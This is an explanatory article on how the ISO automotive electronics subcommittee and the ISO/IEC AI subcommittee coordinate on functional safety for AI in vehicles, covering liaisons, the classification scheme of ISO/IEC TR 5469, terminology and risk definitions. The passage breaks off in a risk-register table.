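# How ISO's automotive electronics subcommittee and the ISO/IEC AI subcommittee coordinate on functional safety and AI

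## The automotive and AI subcommittees and the links between them

Two international subcommittees write standards that apply when a carmaker uses artificial intelligence (AI) in a safety system. ISO/TC 22/SC 32 (SC 32) covers electrical and electronic components and general system aspects of road vehicles, including functional safety. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) covers AI across all sectors. JTC 1 is the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

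A car may brake by itself when a neural network (software that has learned from example images what a pedestrian looks like) detects someone in the road. Vehicle safety standards apply to the braking function because braking wrongly or failing to brake can kill, and general AI standards apply to the network because they cover AI components in any product. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists two general and three automotive documents relevant to such systems.

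Vehicle approval authorities face a similar problem. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal that came before the UN forum for vehicle regulations in March 2025. The proposal said that manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how those features were developed, and that regional AI rules for all sectors may not suit cars. The proposal concerns regulation, but two sets of standards can also diverge if the committees that write them work separately.

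### Functional safety and its documents

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures working correctly. An automatic brake is a matter for functional safety because it protects people only if it acts at the right moment, unlike dashboard padding, which protects them without doing anything.

Functional safety engineers distinguish between random and systematic failures. A random failure happens when hardware wears out or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Engineers can't predict when a single unit will fail this way, but they can estimate the failure rate across many units, and adding a redundant unit helps. A systematic failure is caused by a flaw in the specification, design or manufacture, such as a software bug, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Because a redundant unit with the same bug would fail at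 the same moment, engineers guard against systematic failures during development, through reviews, tests and traceable requirements.

The network in the braking car can also fail in a way that fits neither description well. It might miss a pedestrian pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags because few of its training images looked like that, even though every chip works and the code runs as written. The automotive term for this is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken.

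The IEC subcommittee SC 65A is responsible for IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. ISO 26262 adapts that standard for road vehicles, and the certification firm exida (2025) shows it as derived from IEC 61508. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies in vehicles. According to the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs, engineers applying ISO 26262 ask whether they have implemented the specified function correctly, while those applying ISO 21448 ask whether the specified function is itself safe enough.

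Machine learning makes that division harder to apply. As exida points out, training data specifies how an AI model behaves, so engineers have to show that the data covers the conditions the car will drive in. They have no complete written specification to check the model against.

How much weight a document carries depends on its type:

- An International Standard can contain requirements, meaning "shall" statements against which an assessor can check a product, and it needs the widest agreement. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are of this type.
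- A Technical Specification can also contain requirements. Committees use it when the subject is still developing or when they cannot yet agree on a full standard.
- A Publicly Available Specification can contain requirements too, and a committee can bring one out faster, with less consensus behind it.
- A Technical Report cannot contain requirements. It is there to inform.

SC 32's main document on AI and safety is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a Publicly Available Specification published in December 2024. SC 42's is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a Technical Report published in January 2024. The Technical Report contains no requirements, so nobody can claim conformity with it. SC 42 is supplying requirements in a further series of Technical Specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

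### What each committee covers

Most of SC 32's work is unrelated to AI. According to ISO's June 2026 listing, the subcommittee's scope runs from wiring harnesses, fuses and ignition equipment to functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and it has 165 published standards, 67 in development and 38 participating national members. Three of its working groups are relevant to functional safety and AI. WG 8 handles functional safety and, according to Hengl in *Interview with Moritz Schneider*, continues to develop both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. WG 13 handles safety for driving automation systems. WG 14, on safety and artificial intelligence, is responsible for ISO/PAS 8800.

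SC 32 also addresses AI outside WG 14. Simkin lists an annex on machine learning in ISO 21448 and an annex on AI in ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving. SC 32 therefore has some internal coordination to do before it coordinates with other groups.

SC 42 was created in 2017. According to ISO, its scope is to write AI standards and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. SC 32 is one of those committees, so SC 42 has a formal mandate to advise it, but no power under that scope to overrule it. Two SC 42 groups have worked on functional safety. WG 3, which covers trustworthiness, produced ISO/IEC TR 5469, and JWG 4, a joint working group with SC 65A, has since taken over the subject.

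The automotive subcommittee, ISO/TC 22/SC 32, is easy to confuse with ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 32 because only the prefix differs. The latter covers data management and interchange, and it is also in liaison with SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) includes the number 32 among SC 42's collaborations, but lists it under the heading for JTC 1 committees, so it refers to the data committee.

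### What a liaison permits

A liaison is a formal link that gives one committee access to another's documents. Each liaison has a direction, and ISO lists the committees that can read SC 42's documents separately from those whose documents SC 42 can read.

ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Standing Document on Liaisons* (2021) contains the rules for SC 42's side of any liaison.

1. The committee passes a resolution that approves the liaison and nominates a representative.
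2. It specifies whether it wants a full or a selective exchange of documents, whether its representative will attend meetings regularly or selectively, and whether the subject calls for a joint working group.
3. The representative attends the other committee's meetings where possible, takes part in its drafting in line with the home committee's positions, reports back and passes on relevant documents.
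4. The committee reviews the liaison at least once a year, to check that it is still viable and that the representative is doing the job.

These duties don't come with a vote, because only the national standards bodies that have joined a committee can vote in it. SC 42's representative can argue in an SC 32 meeting that a definition should match SC 42's, but SC 32 is free to decline.

JTC 1 also has a stronger form of liaison, the enhanced liaison. The representative presents the home committee's programme at the other committee's plenary meetings, proposes plans for working together, and looks for chances to hold joint meetings or form joint groups. SC 42 has an enhanced liaison with the JTC 1 subcommittee on information security, and it added another with ISO's health informatics committee in its *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). SC 42's published plans and resolutions do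 not mention an enhanced liaison with SC 32.

In a joint working group (JWG), two or more committees write a document together. Each committee supplies experts and votes on the result, so none can publish a text that another rejects. SC 32 shares JWG 15 with an IEC subcommittee, but that group covers fuses and circuit breakers.

ISO's 2026 listings for the two committees give the following picture of who can read what.

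| Committee | Whose documents | Access in ISO's listings |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | SC 32 | Yes |
| SC 32 | SC 42 | Yes |
| SC 32 | SC 65A | Yes |
| SC 65A | SC 32 | No entry |
| SC 65A | SC 42 | Yes |
| SC 42 | SC 65A | No entry, though there is one for its parent, IEC/TC 65 |

SC 32 can thus follow the work of both parent committees of JWG 4. As the last row shows, the listing has no entry for SC 42's access to SC 65A's documents, even though the two committees write documents together. A missing entry is therefore not proof that two committees work separately.

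### How JWG 4 came about

SC 42 and SC 65A moved from liaison to co-authorship in under four years. SC 42 set up a liaison with SC 65A in October 2019, approved a project on functional safety and AI under WG 3 in April 2020, and at its spring 2021 plenary invited SC 65A to comment on the draft that became ISO/IEC TR 5469. Most of these dates come from ISO/IEC JTC 1's plenary highlights (2024).

SC 42 took a bigger step at its Berlin plenary in April 2023. It agreed to ballot a new document with requirements, which became TS 22440, and approved a joint working group with SC 65A on condition that SC 65A agreed, which it did in July. In October SC 42's chair, Diab (2023), reported in *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* that the group, JWG 4, had held a successful first meeting. A year later JWG 4, which SC 42 administers, had four projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business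 Plan* (2024): the three parts of TS 22440 and a specification on measuring uncertainty in AI systems.

The 2025 plan provides for joint ballots on TS 22440, which sets cross-sector rules, among SC 42, SC 65A and JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI. The automotive subcommittee, SC 32, is not a parent of JWG 4 and has no ballot. It can read and comment, and countries that belong to both SC 32 and SC 42 can consider their car industries when voting in SC 42.

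The committees have not published a reason for this arrangement. A plausible reason is that SC 65A is responsible for IEC 61508, which applies to all sectors, so it is the natural partner for a cross-sector document. SC 32 already had its own AI project when JWG 4 formed.

### What the record shows about SC 32 and SC 42

SC 42 established its liaison with SC 32 at its sixth plenary, a virtual meeting held from 19 to 30 October 2020. An archived ISO listing from that December shows SC 42 as able to read SC 32's documents but has no entry for the reverse. The data management committee appears in both lists, which makes the gap easy to miss. Both entries were in place by 2026. The public record does not give a date for the second one, and the 2020 gap may have been only a delay in updating the page.

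ISO's project entry for *Road Vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, under SC 32, is dated 10 September 2021, almost eleven months after the liaison began. SC 42 therefore had a channel to the document throughout its formal development.

It is much harder to establish whether anyone used the liaison. SC 42 often names its representatives when it sets up a liaison. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), for example, it appointed Alessandro Peluso and Kerem Özsü to two committees on machinery safety. The highlights of the October 2020 plenary mention the liaison with SC 32 but don't name a representative. Under the 2021 rules there should be one, so the name is most likely in a resolution that the highlights leave out.

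Recorded exchanges between the two subcommittees are missing as well. SC 42 approved a formal liaison statement to ITU-T, the UN's telecommunication standards body, in April 2024, but its published highlights up to April 2023 and its two sets of resolutions from 2024 contain no such statement to SC 32. Its 2024 and 2025 business plans both give examples of committees it supports through liaison, and the transport example in both is ISO/TC 204, on intelligent transport systems. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) thanks the liaison from the software engineering committee by name and does not mention SC 32. On the automotive side, the resolutions of SC 32's parent committee, ISO/TC 22 (2022), note liaison reports from two other committees but none from SC 42.

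Each of these omissions has an innocent explanation. The business plans give examples and may not be complete. WG 3 had handed functional safety to JWG 4 by the time Filip reported, and a report from SC 42 would normally go to SC 32, not to the committee above it. Still, SC 42's cooperation with SC 65A is documented at almost every stage, from the first liaison to the request for comments and the joint group, whereas the only documented event in its link with SC 32 is the link's creation. Frequent formal exchange between SC 42 and SC 32 is therefore unlikely, though their experts may talk without recording it in minutes.

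Some people and institutions take part in both subcommittees. Japan's standards body, JISC, runs SC 32's secretariat, and a JISC expert convenes SC 42's working group on AI use cases, so at least one national body could align its views across the two.

The best-documented individual is Riccardo Mariani, head of industry safety at the chip company NVIDIA. Italy's standards body, UNI (2025), lists him as convenor of JWG 4, and he edited ISO/IEC TR 5469 with Takashi Egawa. NVIDIA's *Riccardo Mariani* also lists him as co-convenor of IEC 61508. His biography in the University of Bologna's *Architecting Autonomous Driving Systems with AI* credits him with leading Part 11 of ISO 26262, on semiconductors, and IEEE Computer Society's *Riccardo Mariani* describes him as a known leader in both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. JWG 4 thus has a convenor who has worked on SC 32's standards, which may do more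 for consistency than a formal liaison listing. None of these biographies places him in WG 14 or describes him as a liaison representative to SC 32.

Hengl introduces Moritz Schneider of BMW as chair of the automotive subcommittee's WG 8 and a participant in its WG 14. His two roles connect the work on ISO/PAS 8800 with the people who maintain ISO 26262. Hengl mentions no role for him in SC 42.

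## How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI in safety systems

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which Mariani co-edited, is SC 42's guidance for engineers in any sector who want to use AI in a safety system. Engineers who follow it classify the AI by how it affects a safety function and by how far known methods can show that it is safe. A safety function, such as braking when someone steps into the road, is meant to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event.

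ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. AI can perform the safety function itself, such as braking a car. A conventional safety function, such as a light curtain around a robot arm, can guard equipment that AI controls. Engineers can also use AI to help design a safety function.

IEC 61508 requires engineers to reduce risk in a fixed order of priority, first by designing hazards out, then by adding guards and protective devices, and finally by giving users information. Functional safety belongs to the second step, so TR 5469 has no methods for AI in the other two. For example, it does not cover an AI assistant that explains a car's warning lights to the driver.

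### Usage levels and technology classes

The usage level describes how the AI bears on the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; automated decisions are possible | A network detects a pedestrian and triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system; automated decisions are not possible | A network looks for signs of a failing brake sensor |
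| B1 | Development tool only; the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool writes the braking logic |
| B2 | Development tool only; the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | An AI tool helps to write brake diagnostics |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | Cruise control keeps a longer gap, so the emergency brake has less to do |
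| D | Outside the safety function, with enough isolation to have no effect on it | A voice assistant runs in a sealed-off part of the computer |

AI belongs to technology Class I if engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. It belongs to Class II if those standards cover only part of the task, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. It belongs to Class III if existing standards are insufficient and engineers cannot identify such requirements and methods.

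| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards apply | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient methods known in January 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply |

Level D is the option for a component that nobody can verify, even a Class III network, because the safety argument there depends on the component's isolation and not on the component itself.

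At levels A1 to C, the AI must also learn only during development. A network that kept learning in the car would drift from the behaviour that engineers had tested. At level D, the AI may learn in operation. The wording in clause 8 is softer. There, ISO/IEC refers only to considering systems that learn in operation "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C, so it is not quite clear how absolute the condition is.

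The table has the same entry for Class II at every level from A1 to C, although each level should have its own set of requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469 refers readers to two worked examples for these requirements, but both are at level A1. A team with a Class II development tool can infer that its requirements differ from those for a braking network, but it has to work out how.

The scheme also has no connection to safety integrity levels (SILs), the scale from 1 to 4 that IEC 61508 uses to rate how dependable a safety function must be. The certification firm Nemko lists this as a limitation. A network whose failure could kill someone can be in the same cell of the table as one whose failure could cause only a minor injury, although IEC 61508 requires much stronger evidence for the first.

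### One component, several classes

Engineers usually can't give a whole neural network a single class. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) arranges the parts of an AI system in layers, with the application and the machine learning model near the top, libraries and machine code below them, and the computing hardware at the bottom. The lower software layers are ordinary software. Reviewers can use IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software, to check that a C++ library multiplies matrices correctly, so the library is Class I. The deep learning model that uses it is more likely to be Class II or III.

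ISO/IEC similarly separates the calculation that a model performs from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers can treat the calculation much like a software library, but whatever the network has learned about pedestrians is in the parameters. If an engineer sets the parameters of a simple formula by hand, the result can be Class I. The class depends on whether people can understand the result, so parameters from machine learning can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. The parameters of a deep network are too complex for that.

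### From a property to an acceptance criterion

Engineers find the additional requirements for a Class II component using ISO/IEC's three-stage realization principle, which divides an AI system into data acquisition, knowledge induction and processing. In the braking car, cameras supply images, engineers train the network on them, and the trained network interprets new ones.

At each stage the engineers work from a general aim to something they can check. ISO/IEC illustrates this with a warehouse robot that stops when a network sees something too close:

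1. They choose a desirable property, such as verifiability at the processing stage.
2. They break it into topics, such as how to tell when verification is complete.
3. They select methods for each topic, such as planning how much test data to use and how often to refresh it.
4. They derive acceptance criteria, such as a stopping rule fixed in advance.

The criteria then become part of an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for instance because it is as low as reasonably practicable. TR 5469 mentions an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for its claims, as one way to present this. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) counts TR 5469 among the documents that do not consider safety cases. That is slightly too strict given the mention of assurance cases, but right in substance,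 because TR 5469 gives engineers no guidance on how to build such a case.

Much of the work concerns data. Engineers start with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which identifies hazards and rates their risk, and compare the data with it. They check that every safety-relevant scenario has data, that the test data cover the reasonable variations of each dangerous situation, and that the data are large and diverse enough. They also check that the network's output stays stable when an image changes in ways a person would ignore. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that functional safety should be tied more closely to data than it is in TR 5469. These checks partly do that, but ISO/IEC sets no numerical threshold for how large or diverse the data must be.

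### Which software techniques carry over

ISO/IEC TR 5469 reviews the techniques in IEC 61508-3 in its Annex A and notes how far each one suits AI. Most can be applied to AI, including error-detecting codes, black-box testing, fault trees and configuration management. Coding standards suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is possible for parts of an AI system but hardly possible for the whole. Requirements are also awkward to trace. "Detect all pedestrians" is easy to write, but nobody can list every kind of pedestrian it has to cover, such as a person in a wheelchair.

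Structural test coverage is the clearest example of where the old techniques fail. It measures how much of a program the tests have run, and IEC 61508-3 lists 100 percent coverage of entry points, statements, branches and the conditions inside decisions. If a conventional program contains the rule "if an object is closer than 20 metres, brake", full branch coverage means the tests have included objects on both sides of the limit. This is useful because programmers tend to write a separate branch for each case that matters.

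A neural network typically has no such branches. It runs the same multiplications on every image, so processing a single photo of an empty road can execute nearly all of the code. A tester could report 100 percent coverage without showing the network a pedestrian. ISO/IEC still considers the measure applicable to the libraries and to the code that describes the model, but warns that it is less informative there and that it can be hard to cover the possible inputs adequately.

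Testing how well the data covers situations is more promising than testing code coverage, and Annex C suggests combinatorial testing for this. If engineers describe images by ten attributes, such as weather and road type, with four values each, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values, such as snow and a tunnel entrance, occurs somewhere in the data. There are 720 such pairs, which is manageable, but pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. For more severe risks, engineers can require coverage of triples.

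IEC 61508-3 also has an entry on AI. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, whereas ISO 26262 does not mention AI. The entry's title refers only to AI for fault correction, and ISO/IEC describes the entry as under review.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) raises a more basic objection to choosing methods from tables like these. The tables help engineers implement a specification, but not find functional insufficiencies in it. Annex A does little to address these insufficiencies, since they are mostly in the model and ISO/IEC limits the annex to Class I elements.

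### Backups, supervision and redundancy

Because testing leaves so much uncertain, ISO/IEC prefers designing an architecture that tolerates failures over improving the AI alone. Clause 10.2 describes several measures, which engineers can use separately or together.

One safeguard is a backup without AI. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, odd internal states or implausible outputs, and switches to a conventional controller or a safe action such as cutting the power. Detecting errors is hard because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. The monitor must also switch while the system can still reach a safe state. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, so switching 50 metres before an obstacle is too late.

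A supervision function always keeps the AI within safe limits, for instance by capping the steering angle. If engineers set the limits too tightly, the network merely reproduces the limiter's behavior, and they gain nothing by using the network. For moving systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469 points to barrier functions, a control theory technique for calculating a region that the system will not leave under a given range of control inputs.

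Redundancy means several networks vote. If three networks each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses about 3 in 10,000. But if all three were trained on images without bicycles, they'll tend to miss the same cyclists, and voting will help very little. Engineers therefore combine redundancy with diversity, using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors or hardware.

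Engineers can also change the classification by redesigning the system. If the risk no longer depends on the network, the network moves to level C.

Clause 10.2 also covers statistical evaluation and cites *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020), which assigns the AI a share of the budget for dangerous failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that a network misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, for example, engineers need about 30,000 independent tests without a miss, and the result holds only while the road resembles the test data. ISO/IEC would use such statistics to justify Class III technology too, which is hard to reconcile with the classification table, where Class III has no sufficient methods.

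### The automotive example

Annex B.2 applies the scheme to a car with two layers. The mission layer perceives the surroundings, plans the route, steers and brakes, while the protection layer provides safety functions such as a protective stop. The example covers only a camera, the deep neural network that interprets its images, and the related monitors, not radar, lidar or planning. The network is at level A1 because it is part of a safety-relevant system in which automated decisions are possible.

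ISO/IEC then identifies seven properties and assigns each to one or more stages.

| Property | Question | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | How can engineers specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image? | Induction, processing |
| Interpretability | How can they gain insight into the design? | Processing |
| Generalization | Can the network interpolate across its range of inputs? | Processing |
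| Domain shift | Do the inputs still resemble the training data? | Induction, processing |
| Robustness | Can small disturbances change the output? | Acquisition, processing |
| Diversity | What does diversity mean for deep learning, and how much is sufficient? | All three |
| Confidence | How should engineers treat the network's confidence levels? | Processing |

This makes twelve combinations of a property and a stage, and ISO/IEC works through one of them, specifiability during knowledge induction. Engineers specify the data set, including the amount of data, the object classes, the weather and the split between training and test data, and the labelling policy, which sets how people mark up the images. In the sample policy, two independent annotators mark the lane boundaries in every image pixel by pixel, and a third repeats the work on a random 10 percent, so 100,000 images require 210,000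 annotations.

The third annotator gives a good estimate of average quality. If this person disagrees with the others on 5 percent of the 10,000 images, the margin of error is about ±0.4 percentage points. The check is less reliable for rare cases. If engineers applied the same policy to pedestrians and only 10 of the 100,000 images contained a wheelchair user, the third annotator would see about one of them. ISO/IEC also sets no limit on how much disagreement is tolerable.

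In the car example, ISO/IEC concludes that the AI technology is Class II because engineers can still find methods that satisfy the properties. It shows the analysis for only one of twelve combinations, which is thin support for that conclusion. A careful labelling policy does not show whether the network generalizes or whether its confidence levels are reliable. The warehouse robot example also shows one analysis and ends in Class II, but there ISO/IEC adds that the same analysis applies to all the other properties, which it does not say in the car example.

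An assessor could reasonably put the same network in Class III, since ISO/IEC itself calls ensuring robustness in machine learning "currently a difficult problem". The scheme sets no threshold for how well a method has to work, so it offers no way to settle the disagreement. ISO/IEC describes its worked examples as non-exhaustive and the classification itself as an example. Engineers can reasonably follow the order of work in Annex B.2, but the example doesn't establish that camera networks in general belong in Class II.

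### Criticism and use

The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted TR 5469 without changes in June 2024, and Germany followed in July 2025 with DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The report's lack of requirements may matter less outside standards committees than inside them. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts take IEC documents as guidance on how the profession views its practice, whether or not they contain requirements.

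His main criticism is of the document's conception of AI. He quotes a passage in which a model stores knowledge and an algorithm queries it, for instance to make a prediction. Adaptive control does not work this way. In NASA's experiments with an MD-11 airliner, a network turned the pilots' ordinary inputs into engine thrust commands without being queried, and it kept adapting in flight.

Unlike the passage Ladkin quotes, the published text describes a model as computing outputs from inputs and parameters. That suits a control loop better, so this part of his objection is much weaker. His example still shows a practical limit, because the scheme can't classify a network that learns in flight. Such a network breaks the condition for levels A1 to C, and it can't be at level D because it controls the aircraft.

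In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) apply the scheme to ships that refuel with hydrogen. Their system estimates the size of a leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread. They follow and extend the patterns in clause 10.2 by combining the system with a monitor, a check on incoming data and a human supervisor. They call TR 5469 an initial guide that leaves gaps without recommendations.

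They put the forecaster at level D because a separate conventional system shuts down refuelling at a dangerous concentration, whatever the forecast. Level C is at least as plausible, because the forecaster is meant to let operators act early and avoid emergency shutdowns, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At level D, the forecaster may keep learning in operation and existing standards are enough, but at level C it would have to stop learning after development and, if it is Class II, meet additional requirements.

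## Terminology and the two meanings of risk

Safety engineers and AI engineers can apply TR 5469 to the same network and still misunderstand each other, because they use some of the same words differently. SC 42's shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022), defines terms for AI in general, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, language processing and computer vision. Other committees can use it in their own standards. TR 5469 adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 and adds safety terms, most of them from IEC 61508.

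SC 32's ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 "unless in conflict with safety-specific definitions", in ISO's wording. This rule is sensible for carmakers, who already organize their work around ISO 26262. But it settles conflicts only within ISO/PAS 8800, so a word can still have a different meaning in SC 42's documents.

### Where the vocabularies agree and differ

The vocabularies largely agree on the structure of an AI system. In ISO/IEC 22989, an AI system is an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives that people have set, and AI components are its functional elements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same nesting of components within a system in ISO/PAS 8800. However, a whole self-driving car could be an AI system under ISO/IEC 22989, whereas in ISO/PAS 8800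 the AI system is an element within a vehicle function.

SC 42's vocabulary defines a "model" as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system, process or data. A stored road map would qualify, although it infers nothing. TR 5469 keeps this definition for "AI model". According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 uses "AI model" more narrowly, for something that draws inferences from inputs, as a trained network does. A pedestrian detector fits both definitions, so this difference will rarely cause trouble.

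AI engineers and safety engineers use "validation" for different stages of work, which can cause misunderstanding. AI engineers use validation data while they are still choosing between candidate models, and then assess the final model on separate test data. In the IEC 61508 life cycle, overall safety validation comes after installation and commissioning. If a supplier reports that its detector scored 99 percent in validation, a safety assessor may take this as evidence about the finished product. But the supplier may have used the validation images only to pick the best of ten candidates. In that case, the score is probably a little too high, because the best score in such a comparison tends to be partly due to chance.

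ISO/IEC 22989 also reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. By this definition, a robotaxi that cannot leave the area its makers approved is automated but not autonomous. Carmakers and researchers mostly ignore the distinction. For instance, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British Standards Institution (BSI), describes an "autonomous driving platform" with a specified operating domain.

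Engineers divide a system into levels called abstraction layers. Clause 6.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 maps these layers between ISO 26262, ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/PAS 8800 itself. Skoglund and colleagues explain which automotive document applies at each level. Applied to the braking car, their explanation divides the documents as follows.

| Level | In the braking car | Document that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Item, a function of the whole vehicle | Automatic emergency braking | ISO 26262 |
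| AI system | The pedestrian detector as a whole | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| AI component that is not a model | Code that resizes the camera images | ISO 26262 |
| AI model | The trained network with its weights | ISO/PAS 8800 |

Conventional code thus stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. Such code can matter a great deal for safety. In Hawkins's example of a road sign detector, the pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark or noisy, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state.

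### The item and the equipment under control

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are harder to map onto each other because they divide a machine differently. IEC 61508 starts from the equipment under control (EUC), such as a chemical reactor. One system controls the reactor in normal operation, and a separate safety-related system shuts it down if pressure rises too far. A note in Annex B of ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies this arrangement to cars.

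| Part of the car in TR 5469 | Term in IEC 61508 | Term in ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission layer, which drives the car | EUC control system | Item |
| Protection layer, which can order a protective stop | Safety-related system | Part that guarantees the safety goal |

The match is loose. A safety goal, such as preventing unintended full braking, is a requirement that engineers derive from the hazard analysis and set for the item. The item is the complete vehicle function, so it can include its own protective mechanisms, whereas in the reactor a boundary separates control from protection.

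This matters when engineers apply a general AI document to a car. For example, someone trained on IEC 61508 could assign a lane-keeping network to the control system, rely on a separate protection layer, and give the network usage level C or D, outside the safety function. Someone trained on ISO 26262 would see lane keeping as an item whose malfunction can kill, and could place safety requirements directly on the network. The reactor's solution also works less well on a motorway, where an abrupt stop creates a new hazard and the protection layer may have to keep steering.

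TR 5469's automotive example has the same problem. The note equates the mission layer, which includes perception, with the EUC control system, but the camera network is at level A1, inside a safety-related system. These descriptions can both be correct if the network also supplies the protection layer, or if the mission layer is itself safety-related, as it would be under ISO 26262. The note doesn't specify which of these applies.

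ISO/PAS 8800 has a more workable test for cars. The document applies wherever engineers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to the AI, whether the AI provides the vehicle function or acts as a safety mechanism.

### Two definitions of risk

TR 5469 defines risk in two ways. The functional safety definition, taken from IEC 61508, is the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. The organizational definition is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which comes from ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management.

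In the organizational sense of risk, an effect is any deviation from what people expected, so it can be positive. If a carmaker launches a new detector, the chance that the detector earns a top safety rating and increases sales is an organizational risk. It is not a risk in functional safety, because it involves no injury.

ISO/IEC describes the organizational definition as the core one and considers both valid for AI, but after clause 5.1, TR 5469 uses "risk" only in the functional safety sense. Readers still need to be careful with Annex D, which matches the hazard and risk analysis in IEC 61508 to the risk management process in ISO/IEC 5338, a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. The match helps engineers line up two schedules, but a company with a risk management process has not necessarily done a hazard analysis.

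### How ISO/IEC 23894 approaches AI risk

SC 42's general guidance on AI risk is ISO/IEC 23894:2023, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management*. It is for organizations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. It builds closely on ISO 31000, keeping the same clause structure and adding AI-specific guidance where needed. According to its introduction, the purpose of risk management is to create and protect value, which is an odd starting point for anyone used to functional safety.

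The process has three main steps:

1. The organization sets the scope and context, and defines its own criteria for judging risk.
2. It identifies risks, analyses them and evaluates them against those criteria.
3. It selects treatments and puts them into effect.

Throughout, the organization consults the people concerned, monitors the results and keeps records. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* explains that the organization identifies risks by examining AI-related objectives and risk sources. The objectives in Annex A include fairness, privacy and security as well as safety. The risk sources in Annex B are a complex environment, a lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system life cycle and the readiness of the technology.

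Several of these sources are also topics in clause 8 of TR 5469, which deals with automation, transparency, the environment, hardware and technological maturity. SC 42's two documents therefore give similar accounts of why AI goes wrong and differ mainly in which consequences they include.

### One missed pedestrian in a HARA and a risk register

The HARA in ISO 26262 covers a much narrower set of consequences. Engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, and these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarizes. An example of a hazardous event is a malfunction that makes the detector miss a pedestrian while the car is driving itself through a town and nobody on board is watching the road.

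| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | The collision can kill |
| Exposure | E4 | Driving near pedestrians is common |
| Controllability | C3 | Nobody is ready to brake, and the pedestrian may be unable to get away |

All three ratings are the highest available, and together they give ASIL D, the most demanding level. In the ISO 26262 table, ratings whose digits add up to ten give ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Any lower total gives QM (quality management), which requires no specific safety management. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, controllability might be C2 and the result ASIL C.

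The ratings do not include how often the detector fails. Exposure refers to the driving situation, and engineers assess it on the assumption that the malfunction occurs. The ASIL then determines how much they have to do to prevent or contain the malfunction. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives an example from software error handling, where graceful degradation is enough at ASIL C but ASIL D also calls for independent parallel redundancy. ISO 21448, which has no ASILs, covers cases where the network misses the pedestrian although nothing has broken.

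A carmaker that follows ISO/IEC 23894 could record the same detector in an organizational risk register, with entries like these.

| Effect | Entry | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The car hits a pedestrian | Add a radar |
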